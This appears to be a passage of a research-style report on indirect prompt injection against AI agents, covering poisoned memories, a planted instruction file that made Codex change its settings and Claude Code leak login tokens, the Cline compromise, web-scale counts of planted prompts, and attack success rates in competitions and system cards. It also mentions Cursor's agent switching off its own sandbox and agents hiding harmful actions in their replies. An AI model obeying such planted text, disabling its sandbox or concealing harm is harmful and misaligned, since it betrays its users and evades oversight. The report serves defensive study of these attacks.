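The delay also makes these attacks hard to detect. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some, including those that gradually changed the agent's behaviour, escaped tests that examined one step at a time and showed up only in later interactions.

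Researchers carried out all of these attacks as tests. But the companies that Microsoft found asking assistants to remember them as trusted sources were trying to influence real users.

### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md also carry text from one session to the next, but the agent is supposed to obey them. An attacker who plants such a file in the right folder therefore does not have to disguise its instructions. In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding a planted file of this kind on a customer's computer.

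Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes the file, which looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but included an instruction for Codex to install function-color, a malicious package. The customer's agent tried to install it, but Forever's software stopped the installation. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers could not determine how the file had arrived and assumed it came from a website. Browsers can save files to the Downloads folder without asking, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* says the news site Bleeping Computer confirmed this with a harmless file.

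If Forever's account is correct, someone attacked a real user and the agent began to comply, but the malicious package never ran. Forever is the only source for the discovery and has a commercial interest in the story because it sells this kind of protection. Some outside evidence supports the claim that the package was malicious. The package belonged to a publicly documented campaign, and npm, the public JavaScript package library that hosted it, has removed it.

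In Forever's own tests, Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts when opened in a Downloads folder it already trusted. Most of these attempts used a harmless stand-in for the package. Codex first changed its own settings, and Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) explains that later sessions in other folders also loaded the attacker's server. Deleting the original file would not undo the settings change.

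For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, which redirected the agent's connection to a server they controlled. This worked about 50% of the time and gave them the user's login token, which they could use to take over the account. TechRadar attributes token theft to the file on the customer's computer, but Help Net Security reports that it happened only in the Claude Code experiment.

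The conditions for such an attack seem fairly common. About half of Forever's customers sometimes run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 launches of Claude Code there. Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as intended. This is only partly convincing. Agents are meant to follow a project's coding rules, but their makers could still prevent a file from changing an agent's settings for the whole computer. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such changes, and the researchers found it much harder to fool.

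### How an injection passes from one agent to another

Suppose the office assistant sends its summaries to a second agent that handles purchasing. The supplier's message contains an instruction to end the summary with a request for 500 units, and the assistant follows it. The purchasing agent receives the summary but not the message, so nothing in its context shows that a stranger wrote the request. It normally trusts the office assistant, so it places the order.

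The Codex test included a small version of this. Comments in the code helped hide the delay from reviewers by acting as another injection when a model read them to write the summary. Agents can also infect each other through a shared store of documents. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent retrieves a poisoned entry and, while working, writes more poisoned entries that other agents retrieve. Ge presents this as a threat and did not measure how often it happens.

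In February 2026, an attack on Cline, an open-source coding tool, may have started with one agent and ended by installing another on developers' computers. The previous December, Cline's developers had set up an agent running on Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and that the agent could run commands. An instruction in a report's title could therefore make the agent run an outsider's code. The agent could not publish software, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that built the nightly release. Code planted in that store could steal the credentials for publishing Cline.

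The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and tested the injection on a copy of the project, where the agent ran his code in every attempt. He reported the flaw on 1 January but got no reply from the developers, so he published his findings in *Clinejection* (2026) on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

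On 17 February someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The only functional change was that it also installed OpenClaw, which is legitimate software. The altered version was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, but the number of machines may be lower because one person or automated system can download a package repeatedly. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Rizwan says the attacker delivered no malicious code and took no user data.

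Prompt injection probably led to the theft of the token, but this is not certain. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done with the sorting agent, but gives no record of the agent obeying the intruder. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. He writes that the sorting agent is the most obvious way in, but that it is unclear whether the intruder used it. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a suspicious account opened and closed several test reports in a period that ended on 31 January. According to a statement in the AI Incident Database, Khan did no overt testing on Cline's own project, so these reports were not his. The dates fit an injection well, but they do not show what the agent did with the reports.

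Even if injection was the way in, the attack on 17 February also depended on an unanswered warning, a store of files shared with the release process, and a token that Cline thought it had deleted. The last step was an ordinary software attack in which the developers' computers ran an installation script, which did not require a model to follow planted text.

### What each limit stops and what it costs

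The simplest protection against a single unwanted action is to ask the user first. Someone who had requested a summary would probably refuse an order for 500 units. But users stop reading these questions when they see too many. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that developers always agree to trust a project folder, because the agent is unusable otherwise. Users may also turn on automatic approval to avoid the interruptions, and Friendly Fire requires this setting. It therefore makes sense to ask only about actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

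A second model can check each function call against the user's request. Ge tested five such judges on 1,081 sample calls, and they stopped 93.0 to 98.5% of the malicious ones that came from prompt injection or poisoned documents. The best judge that could run on a local computer stopped 98%, but it also blocked roughly 10 to 20% of legitimate calls. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 calls were malicious, this judge would block 98 of them, along with 990 legitimate calls even at the lower false-alarm rate. Two judges in sequence would block about 92 malicious calls and 188 to 663 legitimate ones. In a test of Ge's complete system, the checks typically took about a second. Ge did not test attackers who adapt to the judge, so the protection may be weaker in practice.

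Fixed limits on permissions do not require the user or a model to recognise an attack. NVIDIA recommends running fully autonomous coding agents on isolated virtual machines with limited network access. This prevents an agent from damaging the rest of the developer's computer, but also from fetching a library from an unapproved site. The limit has to be outside the agent's control, or the agent can switch off its own sandbox, as Cursor's did.

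These measures are less effective when an injection replaces the agent's goal, because each step may be cheap, permitted and apparently relevant. One remedy is to divide the work between agents. In the comparison of suppliers, one agent could read the messages and fill in a table of prices and delivery dates, and another could write the recommendation using only that table and the user's request. If the price field accepts only a number, it cannot carry an instruction. However, this also removes useful remarks, such as a supplier's warning that the discount ends on Friday. For code, reviewers can read the changes themselves instead of relying on the agent's summary, but this takes up much of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

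Ge recommends a similar rule for messages between agents. Each agent should have only the permissions it needs for its current part of the task, and should accept only signed messages in a fixed format. A signature alone would not have protected the purchasing agent, because the office assistant did send the request.

The surest way to protect persistent memory is to prevent any agent that reads outside mail from writing notes, but the assistant would then not remember a supplier's new address unless the user told it directly. A less restrictive rule is to show the user each proposed note, with its source, before saving it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend this together with a log of every change, and OpenClaw says it is considering such controls. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* also covers source labels and confirmation. During a background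 run, the user isn't there to approve notes, so the agent would have to hold them until the user came back.

The defences that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested did not replace such controls. A filter for incoming mail missed about 92% of the attack emails, and a model trained to ignore instructions in outside content stored the false memory 49% of the time. A program that reviewed the agent's whole record of actions missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on an agent built with Claude Code's software kit.

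Asking the agent to list what it had checked and done was more useful. In foreground runs on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, this reduced complete successes from 75.0% to 1.8%, and it makes the reply only slightly longer. However, the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the list and delete the memory.

Instruction files need somewhat different protection, because an agent that ignored them would be much less useful to developers. Forever advises users not to start agents in the Downloads folder and to read any instruction file they did not write. Agents could also run without permission to change their own settings. Developers would then have to change the settings by hand, which seems a minor inconvenience because most of them probably change settings only occasionally.

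## How often planted instructions are found, and what they ask for

Researchers staged most of the attacks described above, so the results do not show how likely an agent is to come across a planted instruction. Estimating that requires searching real pages, messages and software for instructions that strangers have planted. Most published searches cover the public web, probably because it is the easiest place to look.

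### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most thorough of these searches is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, which Soheil Khodayari and three colleagues published in April 2026. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

The researchers searched for fixed phrases because running a detection model on every page would have taken too much computing power. They took typical phrases from earlier research and published attacks, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to produce a list of 3,963 phrases. The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, since a tutorial on prompt injection contains the same phrases as an attack. Two reviewers therefore judged whether the text gave a machine an instruction or only discussed the subject, and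 they classed 12,075 matches (43%) as instructions.

The reviewers did not examine every match separately. Matches with the same wording and surroundings could share a label, and any match in an HTTP header counted automatically. Headers are technical details that a server sends before the page and that browsers don't display. An instruction to ignore earlier instructions has no ordinary purpose there, so counting those matches automatically probably caused few mistakes.

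The 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The rates are therefore

9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 pages per million

285 ÷ 24.8 million ≈ 11 hosts per million

If a research agent read 50 pages picked at random, the probability of it meeting at least one such page would be 1 − (1 − 0.000008)⁵⁰, or about 0.04% (one report in 2,500). Agents do not pick pages at random, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which agents probably read disproportionately often, but an attacker can work to get a page into the search results.

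The researchers then added records from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers, including some that no web page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The larger dataset is useful for studying what the injections contain but not for estimating how common they are, because the researchers retrieved only records that matched a phrase.

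About half of the 15,387 injections were in headers. An agent that works only from the text of a page never receives these, so fewer than the total could affect a typical agent.

Many of the prompts were also copied. The researchers sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of all cases. Some sites repeat the same prompt on hundreds of pages, so a count of pages partly reflects the size of those sites.

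### What the prompts ask for

The researchers labelled each prompt by its apparent objective. The table shows the main objectives and the harm each would cause if an agent obeyed.

| Objective | Prompts | Share of 15,387 | Hosts | Harm if obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 13 | 0.08% | 10 | Data leakage |
| Reputation manipulation | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 | Misinformation |
| Command injection | 157 | 1.0% | 24 | Behaviour change |
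| Garbage output | 8,469 | 55.0% | 1,840 | Loss of availability |
| Protecting the site's data | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 | Usually none of the three |
| Identifying AI visitors | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 | Usually none of the three |
| Unclear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 | Unknown |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one prompt can have several labels. The study's six broad categories contain 20,249 labels for 15,387 prompts, or about 1.3 per prompt.

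Only 13 prompts were attempts to steal data. Nine were for the model's system prompt, and four were for secrets such as access keys. The 13 prompts were on ten pages, which would be one page in 120 million even if all ten came from Common Crawl. They were simple requests, with none of the preparation that went into EchoLeak.

Misinformation accounts for the most prompts of the three harms. Of the 1,521 prompts in this group, with some overlap, 1,040 promoted a product or other content, 542 told the model to cite the page as an authority, 502 demanded a positive review, and 48 recommended a job candidate. Nearly all of the 542 came from one host that had put the same text on 540 pages, which made up more than a third of the whole group. Counting hosts instead of prompts lowers the share for reputation manipulation from 9.9% to 6.8% and raises the share for data theft from 0.08% to 0.5%.

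The 157 command injections asked for actions such as deleting files or wiping a database. There were also 598 honeypots on 18 hosts. These prompts ask an agent to do something revealing, such as visiting a special address, so that the site can recognise it as a machine. The user did not ask for the visit, so on a strict reading honeypots also count as behaviour change, which would raise its share to as much as 4.9%. The harm is slight, though, if the site learns only that its visitor is an AI.

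Another 263 prompts were instructions for the model to change itself, such as by deleting its own training data. Text on a web page cannot make a model do that, so counting these prompts makes little sense.

### Why most of them fall outside the three categories

A typical garbage prompt is a request for random numbers or for one word repeated endlessly. The study classifies these prompts as offensive, but many seem to come from site owners who want to spoil their pages for companies that collect training text for models. One prompt combines a request for random numbers with a statement that anyone who trains a model on the page gives up their own intellectual property.

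The host counts support this reading. Prompts meant to disrupt a model appeared on 1,864 hosts and prompts meant to protect data on 1,795. There were only 2,042 hosts altogether, so at least 1,617 had both kinds. Only 653 hosts had more than one prompt, so on at least 964 hosts, nearly half of the total, a single prompt had both labels.

Identifying AI visitors is another defensive use. Most of these prompts ask an AI to include a certain phrase in its reply. An employer might put one in a job advertisement to spot applications written by an agent. The employer would not be taking the applicant's private data or telling them anything false. These prompts are still prompt injection, so a count of injections will include some that are not attacks.

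In the Common Crawl data, 80.6% of the injections came from the site's operator. Another 17.6% were in material hosted for others, such as job advertisements. Only 1.8%, on 127 pages, were in comments and similar posts by users, though much of the concern about indirect injection is that a stranger will plant text on a page that people trust.

### Whether the number is rising

Many of the injections had been online for some time. The researchers looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, and 65.8% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection. This does not show that the total has grown, because the sample excludes pages that had an injection in 2024 but dropped it before October 2025.

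Google has better evidence of a trend because it searched several editions of Common Crawl in the same way. It used a similar method, described in an April 2026 post: it searched for phrases common in planted instructions, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. The number of malicious prompts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace, the number would triple in a year.

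Google's 32% rise is weak evidence of a trend because it compares only two points three months apart. Google also gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 prompts to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. If "malicious" covers only theft and destruction, as Google's headings suggest, the absolute numbers may well be small.

Google's findings on content agree fairly well with the larger study. It found pranks, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI agents away, and helpful notes to AI summarisers like the museum's line about its winter opening hours. One site tried to lure agents to a page that sends text without end, so that they would waste time and resources. Google saw only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it gave was a site owner's experiment. It did not see significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in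 2025. (People disagree about how reassuring this lack of sophistication is.)

Eight pages per million is a low rate, and many of those pages are not traps for users. In the trade press, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* was more dramatic, describing the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents.

### Cases from security vendors

Several security vendors have published examples of planted instructions from the websites and traffic their products inspect, which include material that a public archive lacks. But these vendors sell protection against the attacks and choose which cases to publish, so their reports are better evidence that a type of attack exists than of how common it is.

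Unit 42, the research arm of the vendor Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases of planted instructions in March 2026. Six were requests for unwanted actions: two for destructive commands and four for a purchase, subscription, donation or payment. Three were attempts to slant an answer, one was a request for a company's contact data, and two were meant only to disrupt the agent. Behaviour change is the most common harm among Unit 42's examples, whereas misinformation is the most common in the academic study.

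Another page, a scam advertisement for "military" glasses, contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI system approve the ad. The methods included invisible text, several languages, and text that a script assembled only after the page had loaded. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such a prompt had fooled an ad checker in actual use.

Unit 42 also gave percentages for everything its products had detected. Irrelevant output was the most common at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2%. Command injections made up only 1.0% of the prompts in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. The difference may come from which sites the vendor's products examine, or from how each group labelled the prompts. Unit 42 did not say how many detections the percentages represent, so readers cannot check this. Its text also puts attempts to get past content moderation at 9.5%, while its chart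 puts them at 5.5%. The larger figure is probably right, because it brings the chart's total to 99.5% instead of 95.5%.

Unit 42 rates the severity of a planted prompt by what the attacker wants the agent to do. It rates a hidden instruction to delete the agent's database as "critical", however unlikely the instruction is to work.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026), from another vendor, Forcepoint, describes ten prompts found on live websites. Four were written to trigger unwanted actions: opening an administrator's page, deleting files, sending $5,000 through PayPal, and making a donation. Two were written to promote a person or a site, one to obtain a secret access key, and three mainly to disrupt the agent's output. The PayPal prompt was on a website that Unit 42 had already listed, so adding the two vendors' cases would count it twice.

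Some of the ten look less threatening than Sewani suggests. The prompt requesting an access key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is hidden text contestants have to find, so the page may have been a puzzle whose maker wanted to stop people solving it with AI. Sewani sees this line as an attempt to hide the injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* also notes several of the examples seem fairly innocuous, although others are more obviously malicious.

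Sewani argues that finding the same templates on several sites suggests organised tools rather than isolated experiments. The larger study found even more copying, but its researchers say their data does not show coordination. People also copy jokes and protest messages from each other, and a criminal would not make money from a request for random numbers.

Zscaler, also a security vendor, has stronger evidence of criminal use. It documented two real campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them, which someone playing a prank on their own website would have little reason to do. Two campaigns are enough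 to show that some criminals have started trying to get agents to retrieve their pages, but not to estimate how many.

The blog post *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that detections of indirect injection by a fourth vendor, Check Point, rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts it observed. These detections come from AI systems in use, so they are more relevant than a count of web pages. But some may be false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one in every hundred harmless prompts would report a rate of 1% even if there were no attacks. A change in the detector or in Check Point's customers could also explain part of the rise. The post does not rule out either problem, so the figure is weak evidence.

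### Instructions inside agent add-ons

Users can extend an agent by installing add-ons such as MCP servers and skills. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra functions through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A skill is a package of instructions and files for a particular kind of task. Both put text written by outsiders into the agent's context, so once a user has installed a malicious add-on, the attacker does not need to appear in the agent's search results.

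The vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers, skills, and ordinary packages from two software libraries. It published the results in November, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine. Of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (harmful instructions in a tool's description), and 16% ran code as soon as someone installed or loaded them. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code on installation or loading, and 44% contained instructions to send data out.

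These are shares of the flagged add-ons, not of all add-ons. If Ox flagged one skill in a thousand, 44% of the flagged skills would be about one in 2,300 of all skills. The article does not give the number flagged, so readers cannot work out how likely a user is to install one.

Another vendor, Island, looked at MCP servers in general and found that about 3.3% of the versions it examined showed at least one sign of instructions or output that could manipulate an agent or its user. That is about 4,000 times the rate for web pages, but the two rates are not directly comparable. Island counted signs, which can be harmless, as more than half of the matching phrases in the Common Crawl search were. Some of Island's signs also concern the user rather than the agent. For example, 0.8% of servers returned output that could hide text or rewrite links in the user's terminal.

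Even so, data theft was the aim of only one web prompt in about 1,200, but of nearly half of the flagged skills. Part of this difference must come from how Ox chose what to flag, since an instruction to send data out is itself suspicious. Data thieves would also have reason to prefer skills, because people install them on agents that already work with their files. A web page reaches whichever agent reads it, and that agent may have no access to anything private.

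Add-ons are also harder to check than pages. Ox found that 67% of MCP servers ran on the publisher's own computers, so nobody else could confirm what code they ran. Ox could identify who owned the source code for only 70% of the servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.

### What the searches miss

The web scans do not cover mail or private documents. The main risk to the office assistant is the supplier's message, EchoLeak began with an email, and ForcedLeak began with an entry in a customer database. None of these would appear in an archive of public pages. Microsoft's review of links in email traffic is a partial exception, but it covered only prompts meant to make an assistant favour a company.

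Common Crawl also lacks most social media, because it skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying. Google says people have observed injections on social media, and it plans a separate study. User posts may therefore be a more common source of injections than the 1.8% in Common Crawl suggests.

A site can also show one page to AI agents and another to everyone else. In January 2026, the researchers reopened the pages that had injections in the visible part of the site's code, and 1,583 of the 4,608 prompts were gone. The owners may have removed them, or the sites may have stopped showing them to automated browsers. The researchers checked by reloading pages in an ordinary browser, but that would not reveal text that a site shows only to a particular company's agent. A search of stored pages can also miss text that a script assembles later, as in the advertisement for glasses.

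The list of search phrases matters most. The researchers report that 99% of the prompts contain an instruction to abandon the current task, and they suggest that defences should check for this first. But many of their search phrases were versions of that instruction, so the 99% is partly a result of how they searched. A more careful attacker would avoid such well-known wording. The refund attacks that Zhang, Bertran and colleagues wrote could work by misstating a policy, and probably would not have matched any phrase on the list. Google also began with common phrases, so it too was more likely to find crude prompts than subtle ones. Both searches would also tend to miss prompts in other languages or inside images.

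This is why the researchers call their count a lower bound. People could estimate how many injections the list missed by reading a random sample of pages in full, but known kinds of injection appear on 8 pages per million, so they would have to read about 125,000 pages to find one of those.

None of these counts, including the 1,521 and the 15,387, covers knowledge poisoning, where someone publishes false information, such as a false price list, for an agent to use as fact. Such information contains no instruction to search for. The 9.9% for misinformation therefore covers only instructions to slant the model's answer.

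## How often agents obey planted instructions in tests

Researchers use controlled tests to measure how often agents obey planted instructions, since searches of the web can show only how often an agent might read one. Published rates range from zero to more than 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in who wrote the planted text, how many attempts the attacker had and what counted as success.

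### Prompts copied from real pages

Researchers usually write the planted text for a test themselves. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues instead used prompts they had found on real websites. They picked 100 different prompts at random, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, so the number of trials was

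100 × 13 × 4 = 5,200

The researchers read each reply to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction and whether it had pointed the instruction out.

| Models | Trials | Obeyed | Pointed out the injection | Gave no usable summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large, open | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% | 12.0% |
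| Closed-source | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Closed-source models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, are those whose makers do not publish the model itself. The 13 models obeyed in 81 trials (1.6%), and small models accounted for 50 of these. The large open models obeyed twice as often as the medium ones, so size does not fully explain the differences. The closed-source rate is based on only five cases, too few to rank those models against the medium open ones.

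The models obeyed most often when they received the page as plain text, with its code stripped out. They obeyed 3.9% of the time in that format, and the small models 8.0%. The rate was 1.1% when they received the page's HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2% when they received the server's entire response. Many of the prompts were in parts of the page that visitors can't see. The HTML code contains signs of this, such as a style that makes the text invisible, but in plain text the hidden instruction appears alongside the ordinary paragraphs. For example, if the office assistant reads the supplier's message as plain text, it cannot tell that a sentence was white on a white background.

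Some of this difference arises because a model that fails at the task also counts as not obeying. HTML pages and full responses were often too long for a model to take in. The models gave no usable summary for 20.3% of the HTML pages and 25.8% of the full responses, compared with 0.7% of the plain text. Excluding these failures raises the rates of obeying only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses, so most of the gap remains. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller still, because the small models were the most likely both to obey and to fail on long pages.

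Plain text leaves out the HTTP headers, so an agent that reads it receives fewer planted instructions but is more likely to obey those it receives.

In six of the 838 trials in which a model pointed out the injection, the model obeyed it anyway. One switched to German as instructed, and others produced the requested output along with a warning about the page. This can happen because writing a warning does not remove the planted instruction from the context. Such cases were rare, but a warning would come too late if an agent had already sent a file to an outsider.

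These rates apply only to summaries. The models had no tools, and most prompts of this kind are meant to produce nonsense or keep AI systems away, so obeying them would seldom hurt the user. Khodayari and colleagues note that other tasks could give higher or lower rates.

By a rough estimate, such prompts would succeed by accident in about one report in 80,000. This multiplies the chance that an agent reading 50 random pages encounters one (about 0.04%) by the rate at which all but the small models obeyed on plain text (about 3%). The estimate is of little use for judging the risk from an attacker who writes a message for a particular agent and makes sure it reaches that agent.

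### Attacks written to win a prize

The public competition that included the omitted-deadline scenario tested that kind of attacker. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. After the organisers removed duplicates, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (3.2%) had succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

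An attempt was any exchange with the agent, including early drafts that the participant never submitted for judging. Participants submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 12.8% succeeded. The lower success rate across all attempts is more useful for estimating how much work an attacker has to do, while the 12.8% rate shows how often an attack works once its writer thinks it is ready.

In 34 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply also hid the harm, which lowered the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply hid the harm in only 53% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5's reply hid the harm in 23.7% of such cases, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its official rate. The official rates are the better guide to harm that the user would not notice. They understate behaviour change,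 though, because they exclude harmful actions, such as payments, that the agent disclosed, so the higher rates are more useful for measuring it.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked for the separate filters some vendors place around their models to be turned off. The supplier who attacks the office assistant would have to guess what the user will ask, and might also have to get past a filter.

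However, the bound is not strict. Participants had to hide the harm, which lowered the rates, and a small number of skilled participants contributed a large share of the successes, so more people of that skill might have raised the rates. The competition also excluded attacks that develop over several turns, which can be much more effective, at least on some tests. Li and colleagues report that such attacks succeeded about 70% of the time against GPT-5.1 in AgentLAB, a benchmark that includes memory poisoning and gradual changes of objective. GPT-5.1 was among the more resistant models in the competition.

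Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that used text-based tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a screen, and 2.5% against coding agents, which can do the most damage when an attack works. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and they suspect that coding agents obeyed least often because these scenarios resembled the models' safety training more closely than the simulated ones did.

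More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a set of difficult science questions and the success rate of attacks against it was −0.31, which is weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than the model's capability.

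The organisers tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the others. Those that worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who does not know which model an assistant uses would therefore do best to develop attacks against the most resistant model. One attack template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

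### Leaks compared with unwanted actions

Earlier tests often gave higher rates. Li and colleagues report that in *InjecAgent*, the 2024 benchmark, attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded 24 to 47% of the time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition, held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. The paper gives separate rates for different goals and for direct and indirect attacks.

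| Goal of the attack | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Adopt a conflicting objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks were nearly four times as successful at revealing confidential information and almost nine times as successful at causing actions. A likely reason is that training a model to refuse users' improper requests helps much less against instructions in a document. But participants chose which attacks to try, and some scenarios may have suited one method better, so the table is not a controlled comparison.

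The difference between the 27.1% and the later competition's 3.2% does not mean that agents became eight times safer. The earlier rates are per session, and a session could presumably include several attempts. The 2025 competition's overall success rate was 12.7% per session but only 3.4% per attempt (about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts of both kinds). The two competitions also used different scenarios, and only the later one required attackers to hide the harm.

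*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) compares different kinds of harm more directly by testing the same models on three small games. In the first, a document contains an instruction to add a certain code word to a summary. In the second, the context includes another customer's record, with a secret in it and an instruction to disclose the secret. In the third, a tool's output contains a request for an action that the user's policy forbids. Each case has a harmless version to check whether the model produces the code word, the secret or the forbidden action by chance, and no model did.

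Without any defence, the models added the code word in none of 16 trials, revealed the secret in 3 (18.8%) and named the forbidden action in 15 (93.8%). In the 2025 competition, indirect attacks also succeeded more often at causing actions than at revealing information. The leak rate is close to the 20% that Alizadeh and colleagues found for most models at the simulated bank, but the tests differ so much that this is probably a coincidence.

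The results support only limited conclusions because there were just eight cases per game and the two models, versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, are tiny compared with those in commercial agents. The third game also counted an attack as successful if the forbidden action's code appeared anywhere in the reply, so a model that merely repeated the tool's output would have failed the test. No software carried out the action.

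The games are more informative about defences. Marking the outside text as untrusted reduced the forbidden actions from 15 to 11 but increased the leaks from 3 to 9. Removing the other customer's secret before the model read the context stopped the leaks, and removing the forbidden action did the same in the third game. This result should also hold for larger models, because a model can hardly reveal a secret it never receives, provided the software can recognise what to remove.

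None of these tests measures misinformation properly. The code word in the first game was an addition to a summary, not a false claim about its subject. "Prohibited content" in the 2025 competition included malicious code, copyrighted text and scams. The evidence on false answers therefore comes mostly from the separate experiments on poisoned sources, and the three harms cannot be ranked by how easily an attacker can cause them.

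### What developers report about newer models

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on an indirect injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran both competitions. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 5.5%. The best model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%, only slightly below GPT-5.5 at 20.8%.

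Anthropic had an interest in publishing a comparison that its own model won, although an outside company designed the benchmark. Gray Swan also gave each developer in the 2026 competition the attacks aimed at that developer's models. The benchmark probably resembles those attacks, so some of Anthropic's progress may come from training against similar ones. This would not by itself explain the lead over OpenAI, which could have trained against the attacks it received.

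OpenAI's figures come from a different test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Direct attacks from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks also succeeded far more often than direct ones in the 2025 competition, though the gap was smaller.

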